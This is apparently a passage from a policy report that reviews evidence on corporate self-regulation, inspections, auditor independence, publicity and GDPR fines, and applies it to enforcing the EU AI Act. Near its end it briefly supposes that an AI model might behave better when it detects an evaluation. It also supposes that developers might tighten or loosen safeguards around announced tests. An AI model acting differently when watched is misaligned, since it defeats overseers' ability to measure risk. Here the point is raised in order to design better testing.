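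By then, the industry had changed the program. A representative told the Duke Chronicle in 2002 that a modernized management system had replaced the earlier codes, and that a new security program included third-party verification. In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King wrote that successful programs tend to have such outside checks, along with pressure from campaign groups or the threat of government regulation.

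An outside certificate doesn't guarantee that a company follows a standard closely, either. Christmann and Taylor (2005), in *Firm Self-Regulation Through International Certifiable Standards*, studied companies in China certified under ISO management standards, which are international rules for how a company runs its operations. The certified companies still chose how closely to follow the standards, depending on what their customers wanted, how much those customers monitored them, what penalties they expected from those customers, and their own capabilities.

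### When companies keep their promises

*Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010), by Short and Toffel, is the study that bears most directly on fines. It concerns the U.S. Environmental Protection Agency (EPA)'s 1995 Audit Policy. A company that finds a violation through its own audit, reports it promptly, corrects it and takes steps to prevent another can avoid the punitive part of the fine, though the EPA may still take back the money the company saved by breaking the rule. This is much like the mitigation credits that Arlen and Laufer discussed, and a company can promise to police itself without intending to do much.

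Short and Toffel used data from 1993 to 2003 on US industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act. They examined which of the facilities that committed to regulating themselves went on to improve their compliance, and how regulators' behavior affected this. They treated close surveillance and an explicit threat of sanctions as separate influences, although people usually count both as tough enforcement.

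Facilities that committed to police themselves were more likely to follow through when regulators closely watched them and their competitors. They were less likely to follow through if they had committed under an explicit threat. The EPA sometimes accompanied its invitation to self-police with a warning of inspections and penalties for companies that declined. Facilities with poor compliance records were also significantly less likely to keep their commitment.

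The finding on surveillance fits deterrence theory. Better detection is unlikely to explain the facilities' improvement, because closer inspection should uncover more violations and make the facilities look worse.

The association between threats and broken promises is harder to explain. Short and Toffel argue that many organizations want to obey the law for its own sake, and that regulators can strengthen or undermine this motive. A manager who volunteers to audit a factory may come to see the audit as part of the job, whereas one who is forced to do it may do just enough to satisfy the regulator.

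But a threat also changes which companies make the promise. *Coerced Confessions* (2008), Short and Toffel's earlier study of the same policy, found that facilities were more likely to report their own violations after recent enforcement against them. Suppose that 20 facilities sincerely want to improve and 50 others do not. Without a threat, only the 20 commit, and all of them follow through. With a threat, all 70 commit, and 5 of the reluctant facilities also follow through. The success rate falls from 100% to 36%, but the number of facilities that improve rises from 20 to 25. A regulator would be right to make the threat, even though it makes the average promise less trustworthy.

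Statistical controls can reduce this problem by comparing facilities with similar histories, but they can't measure a manager's sincerity. The study is therefore stronger evidence for close surveillance than for the idea that threats are counterproductive. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation can't replace traditional deterrence-based enforcement.

The companies that signed the EU's Code of Practice did so voluntarily, but they knew that the Commission would soon be able to fine them, so they fall somewhere between the facilities that volunteered freely and those that acted under a threat. The advice on surveillance is clearer. If the AI Office shows signatories "increased trust" by testing their models less often, it will remove one of the conditions under which companies kept their word.

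*Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2011) found that the EPA shifted its attention away from facilities that had reported their own violations. Those facilities improved their compliance and environmental performance, so the lighter treatment seems to have been justified on average. The EPA could check this with emissions data and later inspections. The AI Office has no comparable measure of a model's risk, and if it stopped testing a developer's models, it might not find out for years that its trust was misplaced.

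### Reviews of the whole literature

A group of criminologists has twice reviewed the statistical research on corporate crime. Both reviews covered government actions such as laws, inspections and punishment, but not companies' own compliance programs.

*Corporate Crime Deterrence* (Simpson, Rorie and colleagues, 2014) sorted the evidence into 40 combinations of intervention, level of analysis and study design, and had enough data to calculate an average effect for 19. Most of the averages pointed toward deterrence but were not statistically significant, and a few interventions seemed to increase offending. Punitive sanctions tended to deter, but relatively few of the results were significant. Regulatory policy, which includes inspections, had a consistent effect on individuals but not on companies.

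These weak results don't prove that punishment fails, because the studies mixed many offenses and penalty sizes, which could easily obscure a real but modest effect. Few of them probably involved a fine close to 3% of worldwide revenue. Research quality is also a concern, because older studies and those without experiments or control variables tended to find stronger deterrence.

Two years later, Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues (2016), in *What Works?*, analyzed 80 effect sizes from 58 studies. Regulatory policy was now the only single approach that significantly deterred companies, though this result varied with the type of study. Combinations of approaches had a consistent, significant effect on both companies and individuals. They recommended regular inspections together with some cooperation or education, and expected a mixture of measures to work best.

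The research organization 3ie, which grades systematic reviews, has "high" confidence in the 2014 review by Simpson and colleagues but "low" confidence in the 2016 review by Schell-Busey and colleagues, which reached the more encouraging conclusion.

Replying to the 2016 review in *In Search of Donald Campbell*, Braithwaite (2016) noted that it raises the research questions of what kind of mixture to use and exactly how to combine punishment with persuasion. If an agency inspects more often, raises its fines and offers advice in the same year, it can't tell from a fall in violations which measure was responsible. Separating their effects requires varying one measure at a time, preferably by choosing at random which companies receive it.

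## Field experiments on inspections, auditors and fines

In 2009 the pollution regulator of Gujarat, a heavily industrialized state in western India, worked with four economists who randomly chose which factories would get a stricter audit. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports the results. Few studies come closer to testing whether a company that faces severe penalties will clean up or only file good reports.

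### When factories hire their own auditors

Since 1996, Gujarat has required its most polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit. An auditor visits three times a year, measures the pollutants in the plant's wastewater and chimney gases, and sends a report to the plant and the regulator. When the experiment began, each plant chose and paid its own auditor. The written rules against cheating looked strict. An audit firm could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row and could lose its certificate for filing inaccurate reports.

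The regulator also imposed real penalties on polluters. In the year before the experiment, it had the water or electricity cut off at least once at about one plant in ten. But some auditors didn't seem to be measuring much. Plants said they paid an average of 24,000 rupees (about $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type, cost about 40,000.

The experiment covered 473 plants. For about half of them, the economists assigned an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Staff from independent engineering colleges then repeated a random fifth of the measurements, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the most accurate auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate 35,000.

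Near the end of the experiment, the same colleges also rechecked plants that still had ordinary audits. The table shows the share of dust readings from boiler chimneys that were just within the legal limit, at 75% to 100% of it.

| | Auditors' reports | Independent rechecks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary audits | 73% | 19% |
| Reformed audits | 39% | 14% |

In ordinary audits, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the dust limit, but rechecks found that 59% of plants exceeded it. Across all pollutants, 29% of readings in ordinary audits falsely showed compliance, and the reform cut that share by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both sets of rules at the same time reported more honestly under the new ones, so better auditors joining the scheme can't explain the change.

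About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants with reformed audits. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* reports this as a 28% reduction. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the drop in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few extremely dirty plants influence the estimate, which shrinks to 0.11 standard deviations if the top 1% of readings are capped.

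The dirtiest plants made most of the reductions in pollution, and the share of readings within the legal limits hardly rose. This matches the way the regulator punished, since an honest audit exposed mainly the worst polluters to severe penalties. The regulator threatened closure or cut off the power in over 70% of cases where it found pollution at more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where plants were less than 50% over it.

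Both groups faced the same law and penalties. The penalties were already severe enough to make the dirtiest plants clean up once the regulator had accurate information, but when auditors depended on the plants for work, the penalties had mostly led to false reports. Raising the penalties alone might even have made things worse, since a plant with more to lose will pay more for a lenient auditor.

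Duflo and colleagues could not separate the effects of the four changes, because every plant in the reformed group got all of them. Auditors reported noticeably more pollution when the accuracy bonus began, so the bonus probably helped. Higher pay without rechecks probably would not have helped, since auditors could have taken the money without reporting more accurately. A tentative estimate puts the reform's cost at about $1,300 per plant and its benefits at $7,300. Gujarat has assigned auditors at random across the state since 2015.

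### Twice as many inspections

The economists ran another experiment in Gujarat at the same time, reported in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018). They roughly doubled the rate of government inspections at a random group of plants. In Becker's theory, this should have worked much like doubling the fine, but compliance improved only slightly.

According to *More Precise Regulation can Lower Pollution in India*, a Microeconomic Insights summary of the research, most plants had installed the pollution controls that the regulator required, and the controls worked well when someone ran them. The extra inspections persuaded few plants to run them. An inspector can quickly see that a filter is installed, but running it costs the plant money every day. An AI developer could similarly build a safeguard, describe it accurately in its documents, and set it so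 loosely that it blocks very little.

More inspections changed little because the regulator punished only the worst polluters and already had a good idea which plants they were. Half the plants got less than one inspection a year, while those the regulator expected to be the dirtiest might get ten. The additional random visits uncovered many more plants somewhat above the limit, but no more at five or ten times the limit. A typical plant had little reason to fear even daily inspections, because it didn't pollute enough to be penalized.

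Duflo and colleagues then used a mathematical model to estimate what would have happened if the regulator had chosen where to send the extra inspectors. They estimated that these inspections would have reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. This estimate comes from a simulation, so it is less certain than the experimental result.

The summary compares Gujarat's system to deterring speeding by impounding the car of one in every hundred drivers caught over the limit. It recommends measuring pollution better and imposing milder but more certain penalties. Gujarat's system was closer to Becker's cheapest policy, a huge fine that almost nobody pays.

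If the AI Office sent every provider the same information request each year, it would be repeating the approach of the random inspections. It would probably do better to focus on the models it has most reason to worry about, and to impose some consequence for moderate failings as well as extreme ones.

### Random inspections and workplace injuries

Inspections did more for workplace safety in California. Between 1996 and 2006, the state's safety agency randomly chose some workplaces in dangerous industries to inspect. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of them with 409 similar workplaces that the agency had not inspected. In testimony to Congress under the same title, Levine (2012) reported that injuries fell by 9.4% and the cost of injuries by 26%. The decline seemed to last at least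 five years, and the inspections showed no sign of harming employment, sales or the companies' survival.

The agency chose at random, but the researchers did not have the list it chose from, so they had to build their own comparison group. In its review of the paper, the US Department of Labor therefore classed the design as nonexperimental and rated the evidence "moderate".

The researchers counted injuries from workers' compensation claims instead of the logs that employers must keep, because inspectors often make employers keep fuller logs. Levine gave Congress an example of how misleading the logs can be. After the federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) imposed multimillion-dollar fines on a few large plants for poor record-keeping in the late 1980s, the injury rates reported by very large manufacturing plants more than doubled.

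The work had presumably not become twice as dangerous. Large fines for bad records had led to better records, and seem to have done so even at many plants that were never fined. It is unknown whether this made anyone safer. The same could happen if the Commission first fines AI companies for incomplete documentation. Other developers would probably improve their documents quickly, and some would report more incidents. That could be useful, but would not by itself make their models safer.

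Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections* reports on a larger study of federal OSHA inspections, which used a true lottery and covered 13,251 of the most hazardous workplaces in the United States. Being chosen for inspection reduced serious injuries by 3% over about four years. If inspections had no effect, a difference at least this large would arise by chance about 7% of the time (p = 0.07), slightly more often than researchers usually accept. OSHA inspected only about 80% of the workplaces it had chosen. For those, the reduction was 4%, or 0.8 injuries per inspection. An inspection cost about $3,400, or $4,250 for each serious injury prevented.

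Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023) estimated a larger effect for the same program in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, with each inspection leading to 2.4 fewer serious injuries (9%) over five years. Within three years of the lottery, OSHA also inspected 24% of the workplaces that had lost it. The lower estimate doesn't adjust for this, which probably explains part of the difference. Johnson, Levine and Toffel also calculated that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by choosing its targets better, which agrees with the simulations for Gujarat.

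OSHA's fines are small, so fear of a penalty may not be the main reason these inspections worked. Levine mentions that an inspector may also give an employer useful information or make managers think about safety. That supports Coglianese and Lazer's view that companies overlook hazards they would be willing to fix. As in the chemical industry, the employer also gains from better safety, because its insurance costs fall.

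### The effect of a press release

In 2009 OSHA began sending local newspapers and trade publications a press release about any inspection that led to penalties above a cutoff of $40,000 or $45,000, depending on the region. In *Regulation by Shaming*, Johnson (2020) used this cutoff to measure how publicity about one workplace affected others.

Press releases were not randomly assigned, so the study used a method called regression discontinuity. It compares what happened around a workplace with $39,000 in penalties and around one with $41,000. The two workplaces are probably much alike, but only the second is above the cutoff for a press release. OSHA had not announced the cutoff, so employers had no reason to bargain their penalties down to just below it. The comparison is convincing for cases near the cutoff but is weaker evidence about a workplace fined $1 million.

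In the 2017 draft of *Regulation by Shaming*, Johnson estimated that a press release led to 1.7 fewer violations at other workplaces in the same industry within five kilometers, a decrease of 73%. The draft estimated that OSHA would need 40 or more additional inspections to achieve the same improvement, while the published version put the number at 210. The figure depends a good deal on the method, but even 40 inspections cost far more than a press release. Serious accidents also became rarer, which makes it less likely that employers only improved their paperwork.

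The fines on either side of the cutoff are nearly equal, so the effect must come from the publicity. Duke's Sanford School of Public Policy reports that a former head of OSHA told Johnson that company lawyers said their clients worried more about being named in a press release than about the fine. The school also mentions a flavoring manufacturer that lost Starbucks as a customer a week after a press release about its violations.

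Johnson's *Regulation by shaming* (2020) found that publicity improved workplaces where unions were strong, but not where they were weak. Johnson's explanation is that bad publicity helps workers demand safer conditions if they have the bargaining power.

Most AI researchers don't belong to a union, but rival companies compete to hire them, so they may have similar leverage. It is less clear what they would demand, because a guardrail protects the factory worker who asks for it, whereas the people most at risk from a dangerous model are mostly outside the company. News that a rival had been fined for missing documents would also push a developer to check its own documents, but not necessarily its safeguards.

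### When a fine becomes a price

None of these studies changed the size of a fine. *A Fine Is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) describes the best-known experiment that introduced one, at ten day-care centers in Israel. Parents sometimes collected their children late, so a teacher had to stay behind. After four weeks of observation, six of the centers began charging parents 10 shekels, about $3, for arriving more than ten minutes late. The number of late parents at those centers rose and settled at almost twice its earlier level, while it hardly changed at the four centers without a fine. When the six centers dropped the fine after twelve weeks, parents kept arriving late as often as they had while it was in force.

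Gneezy and Rustichini offered two explanations. Parents may have felt guilty about keeping a teacher waiting until the fine turned the extra time into a service they could buy. Or they may not have known what would happen if they were often late, and learned from the fine that the worst consequence was a small charge. Either could explain why lateness stayed high after the fine ended.

A much larger fine might not have this effect. The ten-shekel fine was less than 1% of the monthly fee and probably cheaper than a babysitter. If it had been 1,000 shekels, few parents would have come late, whether or not they still felt guilty. Gneezy and Rustichini's *Pay Enough or Don't Pay at All* (2000) found a similar pattern with rewards. Students who were paid nothing averaged about 28 correct answers on a 50-question test. Those paid a tiny amount per correct answer averaged about 23, and those paid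 ten times as much averaged about 34.

Even a large fine can amount to a low price if it is unlikely to be imposed. In the earlier example of the early release, the $1.5 billion fine came to an expected penalty of only $75 million, which a developer that gains $1 billion might well regard as an ordinary business cost. The parents, by contrast, paid every time. But paying a fine under the AI Act doesn't give a company permission to continue, since the Commission can also order it to withdraw the model.

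The first fine could be important because, until the Commission imposes one, developers have to guess how severe it will be. If the first is trivial, they may conclude that they had been more careful than they needed to be, as Gneezy and Rustichini suggest the parents did.

A regulator can also start with small penalties and punish repeat violators more heavily. The EPA does this for air pollution by designating plants with serious or repeated violations as "high priority violators", which then face closer scrutiny and higher fines. In *Escalation of Scrutiny*, Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer (2020) used data on real plants to model how plants decide when to invest in pollution controls. They estimated that damage from pollution would be 164% higher if the agency treated every violation alike while collecting the same amount in fines. This estimate comes from a simulation rather than an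 experiment, and it assumes that plants think several years ahead.

With escalating penalties, a plant caught by inspectors loses more than the first fine. Suppose the AI developer expects to make two more early releases, each worth $925 million after subtracting the expected fine. If being caught once led to such close supervision that later violations were no longer profitable, it would cost the company the $1.5 billion fine plus $1.85 billion in forgone gains. At a 5% chance of detection, the expected penalty more than doubles, from $75 million to about $168 million, but is still far below the $1 billion gain. Escalation makes a limited fine a stronger deterrent, but it can't replace a reasonable chance of catching the first violation, and it comes too late if that violation causes a catastrophe.

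New York's RAISE Act escalates in a simple way, by setting a higher maximum penalty for later violations. The AI Act has a single ceiling, so the Commission would have to escalate through smaller first fines or closer testing.

### Measuring harm that has not happened

The regulator in Gujarat later tried charging for pollution directly. J-PAL describes a trial in the city of Surat among 344 factories with monitors that sent readings to the regulator continuously. Half of the factories, chosen at random, joined a market in which they needed permits for what they emitted. The market put a modest price on every unit of pollution, while the old rules carried severe penalties that few plants had reason to expect. Factories in the market polluted 20% to 30% less than those under the old rules. The monitors alone can't explain the difference, because both groups were installing them.

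No monitor can measure how likely an AI model is to contribute to a catastrophe, and counting catastrophes would take far too long. If each developer had a 1% chance of causing one in a given year and a new rule cut this to 0.5%, a standard statistical formula shows that an experiment would need about 4,700 developer-years of observation in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference. With five developers per group, that would take more than 900 years. OSHA's lottery included 13,251 workplaces and counted injuries, which happen every day, and its main result was still uncertain.

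For more frequent harms, such as fraud or sexual images of real people, regulators could run experiments similar to those in Gujarat and California. For catastrophic risks, they need a substitute measure instead of counting the harm itself, such as how often skilled testers get past a safeguard or how much a model helps with a dangerous task. There are too few leading developers to compare whole companies, so an experiment could vary which models or safeguards get an unannounced test.

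The Gujarat audit reform carries over best to AI because it changed whom the auditors depended on, not how they measured pollution. A regulator could assign AI auditors, pay them from a common pool and have another team repeat some of the tests. It could also check whether developers' reported test results keep falling just below the thresholds that would oblige them to add safeguards or delay a release, the same suspicious pattern as in the dust readings. If they do, someone independent should run the tests again.

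The accuracy bonus would need a different design for AI audits. Two laboratories that measure the same wastewater should get about the same answer, so a large gap suggests that one is careless or dishonest. But when teams test the same AI model, they may disagree because one is more skilled. If a regulator paid auditors for matching the recheck, it would penalize those who found a dangerous weakness that the recheck missed. It could instead pay for each weakness that others can reproduce, since confirming a weakness is much easier than finding it.

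Surprise also matters for AI tests. Ordinary audits in Gujarat took place on prearranged dates, so a plant could switch on its pollution controls for the day. A developer could likewise tighten its safeguards during an announced evaluation, and a model might behave better without any action by the developer if it detects the test. A recheck that looks exactly like normal use would help with both problems.

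Even a perfect test measures only part of the risk. It can show that a model gives useful help with a virus, but not how many people would try to use that help or whether they would succeed. If regulators reward developers only for what such tests measure, Holmstrom and Milgrom's problem will recur, with developers focusing on test scores instead of documents and neglecting what isn't measured. At a minimum, the tests would have to change often enough that developers could not prepare only for the tests.

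## European privacy law: what firms did when fines rose to 4% of revenue

The EU began applying its privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), on May 25, 2018. It is the closest thing to an experiment on how large fines affect technology companies, since no one has imposed such fines at random. The maximum fine is 4% of a company's worldwide annual revenue or €20 million, whichever is higher. The maximum for lesser breaches is half that. The law covers companies in the EU and foreign companies that target people there.

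Like the AI Act, the GDPR imposes some duties that companies can meet with documents and others that take more than paperwork. Companies must keep records of how they use personal data, assess the risks, and report breaches to the regulator within 72 hours. They must also collect no more data than they need, keep it secure, and have a legal basis for using it, such as the person's consent. The wording is often vague. For example, the article on designing products to protect data requires "appropriate" measures that take into account the state of the art, the cost and the risk.

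National regulators enforce the law. A multinational deals mainly with the regulator of the country where it has its European headquarters, which for Google and Meta is Ireland. Garrett Johnson notes in *Economic research on privacy regulation* (2023) that companies may therefore prefer to base themselves where they expect a weak regulator.

### European companies stored less data

The best evidence of real change comes from a large cloud-computing provider's records of how much data its customers stored and how much computing they did each month. *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues, 2024) compared about 16,300 companies that used data centers only in Europe with about 16,400 that used them only in the United States. The paper matched companies by industry and by how heavily they had used the cloud before the law applied. Storage in the two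 groups followed the same trend until the law applied.

In the first year under the GDPR, the European companies' storage fell by 12.9% relative to the American companies', and by the second year it had fallen by 25.7%. Computation fell by 7.8% and then 15.4%. Because these figures are relative, the European companies may have accumulated data more slowly without deleting any.

The drop in computation suggests that companies did more than delete old files, since that alone would have left their computing unchanged. Demirer and colleagues also checked whether companies had moved their data elsewhere, and found similar results for companies that used no other cloud provider and for start-ups, which seldom own servers.

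Holding less personal data reduces risk, since nobody can steal or misuse data that a company doesn't have. However, the researchers couldn't see what the files contained, and some of the data that companies no longer stored may not have been personal. Manufacturers cut storage the most, by 40%, compared with 25% for software companies and 18% for other service companies. Manufacturers may have cut more because they could most easily do without the data.

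The change was also cheap. By the study's estimate, the GDPR was equivalent to a 22% increase in the cost of data, but it raised companies' total production costs by only 0.1% to 0.6%. In the earlier example, releasing early was worth 2% of the AI developer's annual revenue, so giving that up would cost considerably more. The study also left out multinationals, which include nearly all leading AI developers.

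### Websites dropped trackers, then took them back

Most commercial websites load code from outside vendors that sell advertising space, measure traffic or track visitors across sites. *Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) recorded the vendors on more than 27,000 leading websites, using a connection that appeared to come from France. In the week after the GDPR took effect, the sites' use of vendors fell by 15%.

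According to Garrett Johnson's review, several studies found that the number of vendors or tracking cookies fell but returned to its old level within a few months. The rebound doesn't prove that websites went back to breaking the law, because the advertising industry was growing anyway and ideas about what the law required were still changing. But regulators fined nobody in this industry until the end of 2020, even though they had complained repeatedly that sites loaded trackers before visitors had agreed to them.

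The French regulator then set its own deadline for websites, in April 2021, and vendor use fell again. The maximum fine was the same as in 2018, but this time a regulator had named a specific practice and a date. This fits the finding that American factories kept their promises to police themselves more often when regulators watched them closely.

Websites also had more to lose from complying than the cloud customers did. Some research suggests that an advertisement sells for about twice as much if the buyer can recognize the visitor from other sites. Johnson points out that strict compliance could cost some companies more than the largest possible fine. For example, if a publisher earned €1 billion a year from such advertisements and would lose half of that without tracking, complying would cost it €500 million a year. The maximum fine would be €40 million, so the publisher would keep tracking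 people even if it were certain to be fined.

Few publishers face a loss that large, because tracking is legal if the visitor consents. One large publisher lost only a little advertising revenue after the GDPR because its consent rate was high, according to a study of the publisher. A website's income therefore depends on how many visitors click an "accept" button that the website itself designs.

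### Banners, policies and forms

Under the GDPR, consent must be a clear and voluntary act, and withdrawing it must be as easy as giving it. In *Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (2020), Midas Nouwens and colleagues examined consent banners on 680 popular British websites that used one of the five most common banner tools. Only 11.8% met a minimal set of legal requirements. In an experiment with 40 people, removing the "reject" button from the banner's first page raised consent by 22 to 23 percentage points.

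*Automated Large-Scale Analysis of Cookie Notice Compliance* (2024) tested whether websites kept the promises in their cookie banners. Ahmed Bouhoula and colleagues wrote a program that clicked through the banners on 97,000 websites popular in the EU and recorded which cookies the sites then set. Among sites that let visitors refuse, 65.4% probably still collected data after visitors refused.

This is compliance only on paper. Some of it may be carelessness, since a website's owner can buy a banner from a supplier without checking that it does anything. Visitors lose the same privacy whether or not the failure is deliberate. An AI developer could make the same mistake with a purchased content filter.

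A privacy regulator can test websites much more easily than the AI Office can test a model's safeguards. Any browser can show a website's cookies, so a small team can test tens of thousands of sites. Yet two thirds of these websites failed such an easy test six years after the law took effect, so having a test is evidently not enough unless someone runs it and acts on the result.

Companies also updated their privacy policies. Martin Degeling and colleagues tracked the most popular websites in every EU country and found that 72.6% of those with an existing policy had updated it around the deadline (*We Value Your Privacy ... Now Take Some Cookies*, 2019). Policies also became longer. This was partly intended, because the law requires companies to list their purposes for using data and everyone who receives it, but few visitors read even short policies.

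Some companies did poorly even on paperwork duties. Anyone in the EU may ask a company for a copy of the data it holds on them. Two researchers whose work Johnson reviews sent such requests to 15 companies. Almost all replied quickly and sent data, but their answers fell short of what the law requires. Regulators sometimes punish this. In November 2026 the Irish regulator fined the company behind the dating app Tinder €11 million over its handling of access requests, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Irish Data Protection Commission fines MTCH EUR 11 million* (2026).

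*Privacy Law's False Promise* (2020), by the law professor Ari Waldman, draws on interviews with people in the field and applies Edelman's idea of legal endogeneity to privacy. Waldman argues that compliance staff and firms that sell compliance software turn the law into checklists, assessments and training records. The market for such products has grown. A trade association of privacy professionals counted 368 privacy technology vendors in 2023, almost eight times as many as in 2017.

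Interviews can't show how common this is, and the cloud records suggest that ordinary companies did more than fill in forms. The interviews and the records are compatible if companies changed their conduct where it cost little and only appeared to comply where the data earned them money. If AI developers did the same, they would make real improvements in things like record security but be much less willing to hold back a profitable model.

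In a survey of AI start-ups, also covered in Johnson's review, firms reported that the GDPR had made them create new positions, move resources and delete data. But start-ups with customers in Europe used much the same data protection methods as those without. Either the law made no difference to these methods, or start-ups everywhere had adopted them.

### How much of this was the fine?

The GDPR's duties and its fines took effect on the same day, so a simple before-and-after comparison can't separate their effects. The estimated 22% increase in the cost of data, for example, includes both the risk of penalties and the cost of better security and record-keeping.

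Before the GDPR, a 1995 EU directive already restricted the use of personal data, including nearly all the most sensitive kinds, but some privacy laws were enforced so weakly that companies could reasonably choose to ignore them. Research that Johnson cites found that the GDPR's large fines caught companies' attention, and that political pressure on regulators to use their new powers made companies think a penalty more likely. In Becker's terms, the GDPR raised both the fine and the perceived probability of paying it, and it is hard to say which had more effect.

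Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg found that websites with few European visitors dropped more vendors than sites that mainly served Europeans. *Privacy & market concentration* (2020), an earlier version of the study, reported that sites facing greater penalties dropped more vendors. The researchers' explanation is that the maximum fine is based on worldwide revenue, while the gain from tracking Europeans depends on how many Europeans visit.

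The table shows how this works for two invented publishers, assuming that unlawful tracking adds 10% to what each earns from European visitors.

| | Mostly European audience | Mostly foreign audience |
|---|---|---|
| Worldwide revenue | €1 billion | €1 billion |
| Revenue from European visitors | €900 million | €50 million |
| Yearly gain from unlawful tracking | €90 million | €5 million |
| Maximum fine at 4% | €40 million | €40 million |
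| Chance of the maximum fine needed to deter one year of tracking | No chance is high enough | Above 12.5% |

The explanation is plausible, but it doesn't show that fines based on revenue work better than fixed fines. For any company with revenue below €500 million, the GDPR's maximum is a flat €20 million, and many of the 27,000 websites were probably that small. A flat fine would produce the same pattern, since it would also be large compared with what a foreign site earns in Europe. Foreign companies may also have been more cautious because they knew less about European regulators.

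If an AI developer earns a fifth of its revenue in the EU, a fine of 3% of its worldwide revenue equals 15% of its EU revenue. A fine that large would be a strong reason to comply in the EU, or to release a model there later or not at all. Some websites responded to the GDPR by blocking European visitors.

Comparing countries comes closer to isolating the effect of enforcement, because the GDPR's duties and maximum fine are the same throughout the EU. Several studies found that the law had larger effects where companies considered the regulator strict, such as in Germany and Sweden, than where they considered it lax, such as in Bulgaria and Greece. National income doesn't explain the pattern. But the measure of strictness comes from a 2008 survey, ten years before the law applied.

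Demirer and colleagues used the same measure and got a weaker result. In the second year, companies in the stricter countries reduced storage by a further 6.3 percentage points, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out chance.

In Britain, which kept the GDPR's rules after leaving the EU, researchers obtained records of thousands of actions by the regulator and found that it rarely imposed fines. But demand for cybersecurity workers rose by 52% in the industries that drew more of its attention, relative to others. Hiring security staff is closer to improving security than hiring people to write policies. The regulator may not have caused the whole increase, because industries that hackers attack often will attract more enforcement and need more security staff anyway.

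### €4.5 billion in Irish fines, €20 million paid

European regulators have used their power to impose fines, though they have not necessarily collected them. The law firm DLA Piper's *GDPR fines and data breach survey* (2026) counted €7.1 billion in fines from May 2018 to January 2026, including about €1.2 billion in the latest year. Large technology companies received nine of the ten largest. Most other fines are very small. Demirer and colleagues collected 1,730 published fines, a quarter of which were below €2,000.

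The largest fines are still well below the legal maximum of 4% of revenue. Ireland's Data Protection Commission fined Meta a record €1.2 billion in 2023 for transferring Europeans' data to the United States. That was about 1% of Meta's revenue in the previous year.

Ireland accounts for more than half of the total fines but has collected almost none of that money. The figures below come from The Irish Times' *Data Protection Commission owed more than €4 billion in fines* (2026).

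| Year | Fines imposed | Paid by January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | €785,000 | €75,000 |
| 2021 | €225 million | €800,000 |
| 2022 | Just over €1 billion | €17 million |
| 2023 | €1.55 billion | €815,000 |
| 2024 | €652 million | €582,500 |
| 2025 | More than €530 million | €125,000 |

By September 2026 total fines had risen to about €4.5 billion, of which barely €20 million had been paid, according to The Irish Times' *Why it may take years for Google to pay* (2026). Under Irish law the regulator can't collect a fine until a court has confirmed it, and a company that appeals owes nothing until the court has heard the appeal. Companies have not refused to pay, and the regulator says it regards none of the fines as uncollectable.

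Many of the appeals have been waiting for a case about WhatsApp, which the Irish regulator fined €225 million in 2021. In February 2026 the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, ruled in *WhatsApp Ireland v European Data Protection Board* (2026) that WhatsApp was entitled to bring its challenge. It sent the case back to a lower court to consider whether WhatsApp was right.

Appeals and delay reduce the expected cost of a fine. Suppose a company is fined €400 million, has a one-in-four chance of getting the fine annulled, and would otherwise pay it five years later without interest. If the company can earn 10% a year on the money in the meantime, the expected cost is about €186 million in today's terms, less than half the announced amount. Before any fine is issued, the expected cost is lower still, because the company is unlikely to be fined.

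Investigations are also slow. On September 21, 2026, the Irish Data Protection Commission (2026) fined Google €403 million for how it had used people's location data between May 2018 and February 2020, and gave it six months to comply. One finding concerned documentation, because Google could not demonstrate that one of its location features complied with the law. Google's parent company, Alphabet, had revenue of roughly $400 billion in 2025, so the 4% ceiling was more than thirty times the fine. According to The Irish Times' *Google fine of more than €400m a win for data protection watchdogs* (2026), Google had already changed several of the practices by the time of the decision. It challenged the fine in court in November.

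More than six years passed between the conduct and the fine. An AI developer replaces its best model several times in that period, so a fine this late would concern a model few people still used.

The AI Act avoids some of these problems. The Commission supervises model providers itself, so a developer can't choose a lenient national regulator. Appealing to the EU's courts doesn't automatically suspend the Commission's fines, though the Commission will still have to win those appeals.

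Luxembourg's privacy regulator, the CNPD, fined Amazon €746 million in 2021 over targeted advertising. A court upheld the fine in March 2025, but a higher court annulled it a year later. According to CNPD (2026), the higher court agreed with most of the regulator's findings against Amazon but objected that the regulator had not properly examined whether the company had been at least negligent. EU case law began to require this examination only after the fine was issued. The regulator must now reassess the penalty. DLA Piper's total of €7.1 billion still includes this fine, and without it the total is about €6.4 billion.

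The AI Act has required intention or negligence from the beginning, so the Commission can collect the evidence as it investigates.

Amazon changed its advertising practices before the hearing, although it had not lost its appeal over the €746 million fine. The Luxembourg regulator had also ordered it to comply. That order may have been enough by itself, or Amazon may have wanted to look cooperative with so much money at stake. Either way, the regulator got the change in conduct it wanted but has not yet collected the fine. The uncollected Irish fines may also have had some effect, since a company can't be sure it will win. Judging that would require checking each company's conduct, which the amount of the fine doesn't show.

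### Fines under the two newer digital laws

The EU has since adopted two more laws with revenue-based penalties for large technology companies. The Digital Markets Act, which is meant to keep dominant platforms from shutting out competitors, allows fines of up to 10% of worldwide revenue. The Digital Services Act, which covers illegal content and other risks on online platforms, allows up to 6%. Under both laws the Commission supervises the largest companies itself, as it does under the AI Act.

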